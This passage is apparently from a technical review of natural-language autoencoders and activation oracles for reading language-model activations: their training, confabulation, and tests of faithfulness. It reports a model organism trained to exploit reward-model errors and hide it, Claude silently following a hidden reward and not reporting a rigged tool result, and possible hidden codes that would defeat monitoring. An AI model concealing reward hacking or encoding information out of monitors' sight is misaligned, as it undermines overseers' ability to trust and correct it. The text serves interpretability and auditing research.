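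Oracles don't learn to express uncertainty, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they often give vague answers or confidently make things up. They also need someone to ask the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to discover that Claude was treating English-speaking users as "really" Russian.

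### How a natural-language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle section. In a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, the middle section is a passage of English. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. The researchers can't check the text directly, so they compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

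The verbalizer is a full copy of the model under study. The researchers prompt it to describe an activation vector in four or five short snippets. The prompt contains one special token, whose embedding they replace with the vector multiplied by a constant. In open models, they choose a constant that makes the inserted vector much longer than a normal embedding. They suspect that the extra length lets the vector pass through the early layers without much change and reach the layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens.

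The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. For an activation from layer 24 of a 36-layer model, it keeps only the first 24 layers. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and the researchers take its layer-24 activation at the last token. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this activation comes from a model that has just read a description, whereas the target activation comes from a model partway through some other text. A learned matrix and a constant vector convert the first activation into the second.

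Write V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and z for the text. The training minimizes the reconstruction error, or loss:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h)

The average runs over activations collected from a large body of text. The researchers rescale the activations to length 1, so the loss depends on their direction and not their length. To get a score that is easier to interpret, they compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

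FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. For example, if always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA has an error of 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and doing no better than guessing the average gives 0.

### The warm start and the reinforcement learning step

This training can't start from two plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe each truncated passage. They then train the verbalizer to produce the description from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to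 0.4.

Claude sees only the text, never the activation. It is prompted to list the four or five features of the passage that would be most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next, and to say what the model "must be 'thinking about'" when the text breaks off. For a passage about Korean history that stopped mid-name, at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted the formal style of a chronicle, the move to a cabinet meeting on the following day, and the need to finish the word "Joseon". These are sensible guesses about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces biases they can't identify.

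After the warm start, the researchers stop using Claude's descriptions and train both models on the reconstruction error. They train the reconstructor in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. That doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it picks one word at a time from a fixed vocabulary, and the error can't pass back through those choices. They instead train it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. The average is 0.30, so training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. The verbalizer and reconstructor both change at every step, so each adapts to the other.

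The researchers also penalize the verbalizer for drifting from the style it learned in the warm start. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it assigned just after the warm start. Training therefore balances better reconstruction against staying close to that style.

The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. Training the NLA for the open model Gemma-3-27B from an FVE of 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors. Anthropic also released NLAs for several open models, and most of the independent tests have used these. The one for Qwen2.5-7B has an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text it was trained on, according to its model page, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

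An FVE of 0.7 and the J-space's maximum of 10% of the variance measure different things. The J-space figure counts only the variance that a short sum of fixed word directions captures. The FVE also includes what the reconstructor, which is most of a language model, can infer beyond what the text states. If the text quotes the last few words of a passage, for instance, the reconstructor can compute their grammar and likely continuation.

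This effect seems to be large. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions, which was about the final token. It reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained on the whole descriptions. FVE is also a poor guide to how useful the text is. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three Claude NLAs but did best on four out of five tests of whether its text contained information the researchers expected to find in the activation. All three improved on these tests during training, though sometimes only slightly, as when the score for Opus 4.6 on one test rose from 83% to 86%.

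### Chalnev's independent version

Slava Chalnev developed almost the same method at about the same time, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. Chalnev's verbalizer was an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B that described each activation in at most 128 tokens. The descriptions were specific enough for the reconstructor to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.

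They still left out information that the activation contained. Chalnev gave the model multiplications with two-digit answers and decoded the activation just before the answer. The decoded text never gave the exact answer, and it included the right first digit only about half the time. A probe on the same activations got the first digit right every time.

Chalnev was also sceptical of the training objective, which rewards the verbalizer for writing something that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original one. A guess at the original text can do that as well as a description of the model's state. Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote the text, but they can't reproduce it in full, because the researchers train on activations from contexts longer than the 500 tokens the verbalizer can write.

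### What the loss doesn't require

The loss compares two vectors, so it doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and in some of their early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The warm start and the penalty for drifting from it keep the text in normal English, but neither checks the text against the activation.

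Šekrst and Geld make the related point that a good reconstruction only shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found this pattern in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructor matched activations to their own descriptions rather than those of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it did little better than chance at distinguishing a description from a copy with one claim made false.

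The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a hidden code, in which the choice of words or punctuation carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, which should break such a code but keep the meaning. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also remove information, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

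Denamganaï's outside test had a similar result. It measured damage as the distance that rewriting a description moved the reconstruction, divided by the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. Paraphrases by a model not involved in the NLA's training caused median damage of 2.1%, although about one in twenty caused more than 25%. Shuffling all the words caused 15.2%.

The figure for random order is surprisingly small, since shuffling a description's words destroys most of the information about who did what to whom. If the reconstructor hardly needs word order, training does little to make the verbalizer get these relations right, even though expressing them is the main advantage of sentences over lists. Denamganaï tested only one small NLA, so this may not hold for the larger ones.

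Paraphrasing and translation would also fail to detect a code carried by the meaning of the text. Suppose a verbalizer mentions a bakery whenever the activation has a certain grammatical property. A French translation would still mention a bakery, so the reconstructor could still infer the property, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model was thinking about bread.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that something like this can happen. The researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start, although Claude still tended to quote the final word correctly. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on normal descriptions. By the end of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.68 and 0.70, even though nearly all the first NLA's claims were still false. The paper's two possible explanations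 are that the few true details, such as the final word, are enough for a good reconstruction, or that the false claims vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn.

Reinforcement learning does remove some kinds of unfounded text. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, and it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Training creates pressure to drop such a sentence because it is the same for every activation and takes up space without helping the reconstructor. This pressure doesn't apply to false claims that help the reconstructor, as they can when they vary with the activation.

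### Changing the model by editing the text

A high FVE doesn't show that the text is accurate, so accuracy needs separate evidence. One approach is to edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Text decoded at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results:

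Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then added this difference to Claude's activation at the line break, with a strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

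This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect Claude's output, and that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the activation correctly, because a researcher could probably get a similar Δ by running two handwritten texts, one about a rabbit and one about a mouse, through the reconstructor. Adding a "mouse" direction may also make Claude more likely to say "mouse" without changing any plan.

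A further experiment addresses the last of these problems. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code that rewarded even numbers in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the decoded text did. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the decoded text and steered Claude with the resulting difference vector. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit replaced only the word for the reward, so it can't have worked by directly making odd numbers more likely.

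Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which Δ carries the content of the edit into the model, and Claude responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice of number, but not that it contains a belief. The weaker reading seems safer, especially since the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

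### Checking the text against other evidence

In the language-switching case, the researchers found faulty training data that supported what the NLA had suggested. They also checked the decoded text more systematically by counting how often it mentioned each language in five conversations where Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The text repeatedly mentioned the language Claude would switch to, long before Claude wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random wouldn't produce this pattern.

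The Russian conversation included the word "vodka", which could have suggested Russian to either Claude or the verbalizer. When the researchers replaced it with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian, so "vodka" wasn't necessary for the switch. This lends some support to the NLA output over the J-lens output, which contained nothing Russian for the early part of that message. But it doesn't show that Claude's activations represented Russian at the exact positions where the NLA output mentioned it.

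The researchers checked another case with a different interpretability method. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. The decoded text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude was reading the question, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

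### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The Claude Haiku 3.5 model organism, the one that puts chocolate into every recipe, has a hidden motivation to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The researchers trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, then taught it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

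Without access to the training data, an automated investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited these errors. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts when it could use an NLA, and in less than 3% when it couldn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases" in text decoded from the reply. This worked with an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network, but the text from an NLA for a later layer didn't mention reward models.

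NLAs clearly helped here, although the investigator still failed in most attempts. It didn't find significantly more of the odd habits with an NLA than without one. The NLA mainly helped the investigator connect a habit to the motivation behind it. When the investigator could search the documents from the first stage of training, the search worked well by itself and adding an NLA made no difference.

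The result is more useful for auditing than as evidence that NLAs read activations accurately. The researchers trained the NLA on general text that didn't include the invented study, but they built the verbalizer from the misaligned model, whose weights already contained the study. A slight hint in the activation may have been enough for the verbalizer to recall the rest. An auditor may not mind, since they learn what the model knows either way. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the text came from the activation. The test of activation oracles on fictional people avoided this problem by using oracles that hadn't been trained on the facts.

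### Concepts that the model didn't report

In July 2026, an independent researcher tested whether NLAs can read the part of an activation outside the J-space, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B and the NLA that Anthropic had released for it.

The researcher made vectors for 24 concepts, including elephants, secrecy and loneliness. Each vector was the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about elephants", minus the average activation for 100 other words. The researcher then split each vector into an inside part, which lay along the r directions that a J-lens responds to most strongly, and an outside part, which was the remainder. This boundary is looser than one that limits the inside part to a sum of at most 25 word directions. The researcher scaled each part up to the length of the whole vector, added it to Llama's activations, and asked Llama whether it noticed an injected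 thought.

With r set to 2,000 out of a possible 8,192, Llama named the concept 80% of the time when the researcher injected the inside part and never when it was the outside part. The NLA named the concept every time in both cases, and named none of the concepts when nothing was injected or the injected vector was random. In neutral text, the outside part still made Llama far more likely to produce the word for the concept, even though Llama denied noticing anything.

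The researcher also combined the inside part of one concept with the outside part of another. With "justice" inside and "loneliness" outside, Llama mentioned only justice, while the NLA's text mentioned both. Over 12 trials, Llama named a concept three times, always the inside one. The NLA's text mentioned both concepts in all 12.

The claim about what Llama can report depends heavily on where the boundary is, and the researcher chose 2,000 after trying several values. In an earlier run with 16 concepts and r set to 200, Llama showed the reverse pattern, naming the outside concept about half the time and never the inside one. The finding that the NLA can read the outside part is more robust, since the NLA had already named 83% of the outside concepts in a small first run at 200.

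An injected concept is also much easier to read than most of what a model represents, because it is a single idea at an artificially high strength. When the researcher made the concept a minor part of the activation, the NLA named it only 46% of the time. In a brief test on counting the characters in a line of text, the NLA never gave the count, which the J-lens can show. Instead, it produced vague and partly invented descriptions of the situation.

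## Why decoded text says false things

A confabulated claim can be false, or it can be true but have no basis in the activation. Psychologists use the same word for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented details and believe them. A decoder can likewise invent details without intending to mislead, because it writes whatever its training has made likely, and an invented name can be as likely as the right one.

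How easily a reader can catch a bad claim depends on its subject:

| | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **False claim about the input** | The passage cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. | Read the passage |
| **False claim about the model's thinking** | The model suspects that the passage is a forgery. | No direct check |
| **Claim too vague to be wrong** | The model is processing text. | Nothing to check |

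The forgery example is made up. The claim about the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty, comes from an NLA's description of a passage that was about Korean historical records but didn't include that source.

Vague claims matter because a decoder can reduce its errors by saying less. Denamganaï proposes measuring how informative a claim is by how rarely it is true:

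informativeness = −log(share of all activations for which the claim is true)

If a claim's informativeness is scored as the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of activations it is true of, a claim true of one activation in a thousand scores about 10, and a claim true of half of them scores 1. "The model is processing text" is always true and scores 0. A decoder that wrote only such sentences would never make a false claim, so a low rate of false claims is an improvement only if the text is still informative.

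### Which claims about the text are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, including the passage about Korean records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims, sorted them by specificity, and judged whether the passage supported them. Haiku made some mistakes, but the researchers found it generally reliable.

Claims about themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", were right more often than claims that named a person or gave a supposed quotation. The false claims were usually related to the passage in some way. For example, an NLA might name the wrong Korean chronicle but correctly identify the subject as Korean history. The researchers therefore recommend reading the decoded text for its themes and distrusting individual details.

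They also tested whether the reconstructor could be used to identify false claims, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But both patterns were too noisy in individual descriptions to show which claims to believe.

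Repetition is a more practical sign that a claim is true. The researchers decoded the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim from the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if many invented details are random, since the verbalizer samples its words and is unlikely to invent the same name ten times. But neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so a verbalizer that consistently misreads some pattern could repeat the mistake at all ten positions.

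The rule can also discard real but brief events. In the case where a rigged tool returned 492 and Claude reported 491, the decoded text mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone beforehand. That reading is plausible, but it relies on a claim we would distrust under the repetition rule.

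In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though false claims contribute less to reconstruction than true ones do. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models with the same method and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. These claims took up more than half of the words.

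Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted claims that were verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also counted anything that the text neither stated nor implied. Under the second definition, a correct statement about what the model was planning could count as confabulation. But such statements are unlikely to make up most of a figure as high as 76%, especially when so many of the errors involve names and quotations.

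### Where the invented details come from

A verbalizer has to turn one vector into several sentences of normal English, which is full of names, dates and quotations. Suppose an activation encodes "Korean court records" but not which records the passage discusses. A language model trained on Korean history can easily supply a title, and the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is an obvious guess.

An example from Lek and colleagues shows this kind of guessing. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. Within a few lines, the NLA's description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, the surname as "Scott Gellell" and the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The verbalizer got the theme right. It may also have picked up some of the spelling, because "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look a little like "Grizzell", and then guessed the rest.

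A question can make guessing worse because the decoder can base its guess on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalizers further to answer questions, as activation oracles do. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one of these oracles confidently invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than those in ordinary NLA text, which is not steered by a question. Simple changes to a question's wording also shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

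The warm start probably taught the verbalizer to name specifics. The prompt for the descriptions told Claude to "be specific and precise" and encouraged it to include examples from the text. Claude could quote the passage correctly, but the verbalizer had to produce the same description from a single activation. Even when the activation didn't contain a name, the verbalizer could learn that the description should include one. In the experiment with a deliberately false warm start, the NLA's claims were still almost entirely false at the end of training, which fits this explanation. Comparing against a warm start that avoided names would test it more directly.

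Reinforcement learning could correct the habit only if a wrong name noticeably increased the reconstruction error. In Denamganaï's test of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, making one claim in a description false increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by only 0.06 degrees. Substituting a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees, about 400 times as much. Across 35 comparisons, the original description gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation than the false copy did 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

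Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found 93% of this NLA's claims unsupported or contradicted. Many comparisons were probably between a description with several errors and the same description with one more, so the 60.2% is a poor measure of whether the reconstructor can distinguish true descriptions from false ones. It is still good evidence that changing a detail hardly affects the loss as long as the theme stays the same, which means training does little to make the details accurate.

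Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage confabulation directly, because the rate of false claims stayed flat. But the rate rose in the open models, which suggests that reinforcement learning sometimes does encourage it. In the Claude NLAs, at least, false claims were already common when reinforcement learning began, so it seems to have just failed to remove them.

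### Whether a false detail still carries information

Decoded text that is mostly unsupported can still reveal a lot about the source passage. Lek and colleagues gave the descriptions from the four released NLAs to another language model, without the source passage, and asked it to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates. The model chose correctly at least 96.6% of the time.

They also tested for finer distinctions in the NLAs they had trained themselves. They paired each description with the description of a closely related text that called for a different answer, just as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" call for different answers to "Who lent the book?" After the warm start, the reader's correct answer was typically about two to three times as likely with the right description as with the wrong one. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning,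 it was about three to eleven times as likely, so the descriptions had become more informative even though more of their claims lacked support.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, suggests that the false details carry much of this information. The post describes an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B in which about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations had no support in the input. Replacing these with others of the same kind, such as "Redmond, WA" with "Austin", lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and styles while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was larger on Anthropic's public NLAs, where the same changes lowered the FVE by 0.394 and 0.103.

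The invented names may encode information through their meaning, like the bakery that signalled a grammatical property in the earlier example. "Kristopher Ellis" could convey to the reconstructor that the passage is about an English-speaking man's full name, in fewer tokens than a literal description would need. If the names were random, swapping them for other invented names would make little difference.

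The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because it replaced true and false specifics together. Some of the fall in FVE must come from replacing the roughly 10% that were correct, and these may account for a disproportionate share of it. An NLA trained to describe little more than the final token can reach nearly the normal FVE, so replacing a correct quotation of that token could lower FVE a lot. Replacing a detail also gives the reconstructor false information, whereas the deletions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues only withheld information. This difference could explain why specifics look so important in the replacement experiment and false claims look less important in the deletion experiment.

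An untrue sentence therefore seems able to encode something, but that doesn't make it any safer to believe. The reconstructor has learned which parts of a false name to rely on, but a human reader hasn't. The problem is worse for a sentence about the model's intentions, because the reader can't check it against the passage.

### Rewarding text that matches the input

The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy during training. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a simple version. A program extracts the names and numbers from each description and rewards the verbalizer for the share that appear word for word in the input. Over 800 further training steps, that share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. So in this NLA, making the details more accurate didn't worsen reconstruction. But more than half of the names and numbers still didn't match,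 and a verbalizer can get this reward by copying names from the text without describing what the model is doing with them.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model as the judge. They worked with NLAs for Qwen3-8B. For each description, Claude Opus 4.8 saw the text up to the activation's position and four continuations sampled from the model. It then gave the description a score s from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims about both. The reward became

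reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

with β set so that the judge's score accounted for roughly half of the variation in the reward.

Applying this reward throughout training made false claims rarer, but apparently by making the text vaguer. One source text announced a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's description mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, which are unrelated to Cornell. The description from the NLA trained with the judge throughout mentioned an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less specific.

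This happened even though the judge's instructions gave vague statements almost no credit, probably because wrong claims carried a large penalty. Suppose a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong name loses 1 point, and the verbalizer names the right university 20% of the time. Naming one then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while leaving it out earns 0. The verbalizer therefore scores higher by hedging unless it can learn to read the name from the activation, which is impossible if the activation doesn't contain the name.

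Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained normally for 500 steps and added the judge only for a final 50. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text, while a rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Most of their other tests showed no meaningful decline. The short phase seems clearly better than using the judge throughout, but some of the improvement may come from the verbalizer making fewer doubtful claims. They measured accuracy as correct claims divided by correct plus incorrect claims, so dropping a doubtful claim raises the score even if no correct claim replaces it. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also graded the final accuracy test, so the verbalizer may have learned what that particular model marks as correct.

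Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, designed a reward that makes hedging less attractive. Their method, AVPO, trains a decoder to write out the source text itself, up to 64 tokens long, from the activation at its last token. A separate language model then answers questions using only the decoder's text. The reward for each attempt is

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

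G measures whether the decoder's text supports a correct answer about the gist, and D does the same for a detail. A measures how much the names and numbers in the text overlap with those in the source. If the source says that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony in 2002, "an award ceremony was held" gets no credit for A, and neither does a sentence with the wrong host and year.

The decoder writes eight versions for each activation, and training makes higher-scoring versions more likely than lower-scoring ones. After four rounds, a decoder for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.593 on gist and 0.624 on details, up from 0.415 and 0.500. The best of the earlier decoders, which answer questions directly from the activation, scored 0.454 and 0.531.

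The researchers also tested the decoders on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text they hadn't trained on. LatentQA, activation oracles and a similar method called UAV nearly always supplied a name for the patient, and it was usually wrong:

| Decoder | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% |
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
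| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO before the reward | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No information about the patient | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, but it didn't recover more of them. Zhao and colleagues call this a conservative failure, in which the decoder omits a missing detail instead of inventing one. For most purposes, that is an improvement, but the rate of invented names was already low before the reward and rose slightly afterwards. The low rate seems to come from separating decoding from question answering, so no question prompts the decoder to produce a name. After the reward, accuracy on the patient's sex also fell to the level of an uninformed guess, and the share of outputs with heavy repetition on the main test set rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

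Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation without comparing the text with the input at all. They point out that the usual loss gives no credit for some correct information. Since activations have length 1, the lowest loss that any reconstructor can achieve for a description z is, on average,

lowest loss = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z might describe. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing north, south, east and west. Their average is zero, so the lowest loss is 2. The description "east or west" correctly rules out half of them, but east and west also average to zero, and the loss stays at 2. A verbalizer that is unsure between two possibilities may therefore get no reward for writing down what it does know.

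Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is now enough to identify east, so it earns a reward. Across three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with less growth in confabulation and fewer writing errors than the standard method. It didn't eliminate confabulation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording. They chose not to reward agreement with the source text because doing so would bias the descriptions away from information that only the activation can provide.

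### Whether accuracy about the text extends to thoughts

That concern applies to every method that rewards agreement with the input, because none of these tests can check claims about what the model hasn't written down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results on confabulation cover only claims about the input.

There is some reason to think that accuracy about the text and accuracy about the model's state go together. The same verbalizer writes both kinds of claim from the same activation, so a general tendency to guess should affect both. If it invents a university when it lacks the name of one, it may invent a motive in the same way. Many of the important claims about a model's state are also closer to themes than to details, and themes are more reliable. For example, "the model suspects a test" is more like "the passage is about Korean history" than like a quotation.

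A reader of decoded text can mistake the subject of a conversation for the model's own thought. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 real coding sessions for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, they flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. In both cases, the decoded text may have been accurate about the subject but given the wrong impression of whether Claude believed it was being tested.

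Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, about what the activation encodes, and about the model's whole process, such as its plans. Claims about the input are the easiest to test. If a decoder often gets them wrong, we have good reason to doubt its claims about plans, since plans are probably no easier to read and nobody can correct claims about them during training. Accurate claims about the input are much weaker evidence that its claims about plans are true, because a decoder can learn to recover or guess a passage's words without getting any better at describing plans.

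Bazzani and Mossing based their reward on a judge's scores. They instructed the judge that claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, should "earn nothing and cost nothing", so an invented motive brought no penalty by itself. But they also reserved the lowest score for descriptions that were mostly invented, wrong or uncheckable. A description devoted to the model's thoughts could therefore have scored badly even if it was entirely true.

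Results on one of their tests did get worse after the final phase. The test measures how often the decoded text mentions a concept that the researchers added to the activations and that needn't appear in the passage. A verbalizer that has learned to write only what the passage supports would probably omit such a concept. The decline doesn't prove that this happened, and there was no comparable loss on tests of secret words and unwritten steps in mathematics. Still, the text became more accurate about the passage while, on this test, revealing less of what was in the activations.

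## Whether the text reports the model or the decoder's guess

A true description of an activation may contain nothing new. If a user asks which currency Switzerland uses and a decoder outputs "the model is thinking about Swiss francs", we could have guessed that from the question. To be useful, a decoder has to provide privileged information, meaning information about a model that we can get from its internals but not from its visible text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that also excludes anything we could find out by prompting the model.

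A decoder can give correct answers without any privileged information. It may recover the text the model was reading and then paraphrase it, which is called text inversion. Or it may answer from its own knowledge, since it is a language model too. Each possibility has a control:

| Where a correct answer might come from | Control |
|---|---|
| The text the model was reading | Give an ordinary language model the text and the question, but no activation |
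| The decoder's own knowledge or guesswork | Ask the decoder the same question without an activation |

If a control scores as well as the decoder, the decoder's score is no evidence that it read the model's state, though it may have. Similarly, Denamganaï argues formally that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on truths that are in the activation and not in the input.

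### Benchmarks that need no activations

Li and colleagues applied the text-only control to a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that decoders work. Its questions concern simple facts, such as the currency of a country, the sport of an athlete or the maker of a product. The study tested Patchscopes, which reads one activation, and the LatentQA decoder, which reads the activations at every position of one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA decoder averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text and the question also averaged 64%. For Ministral-8B, the text-only copy averaged 68%, compared with 61% for the LatentQA decoder and 27% for Patchscopes.

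They also checked whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its layer-15 activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama's answers scored 64% on average across the six kinds of question, compared with 61% for the LatentQA decoder reading the same layer. Texts rebuilt from a single activation were much less accurate, but good enough to match Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

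A fair test needs facts that the model knows and the decoder doesn't. Li and colleagues therefore trained Llama on biographies of invented people and asked the decoders about them. In one version of the dataset, the facts fitted the background that a person's name suggests. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and in a third they made up the facts as well as the names. These are the results for the person's country:

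| Facts about each person | Text only | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% |

The other rows suggest that the decoder reached 72% by guessing from the names, not by decoding the activations. When it read activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

The reverse test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained the decoder on made-up facts and used a version of Llama that had not been trained on them. A decoder that reported only what Llama had learned should have failed, but it averaged about 27% across six questions. When Llama had also learned facts of this kind, the average was about 24%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of both scores is luck. Still, whether Llama had learned the facts seems to have made little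 difference to the decoder's answers.

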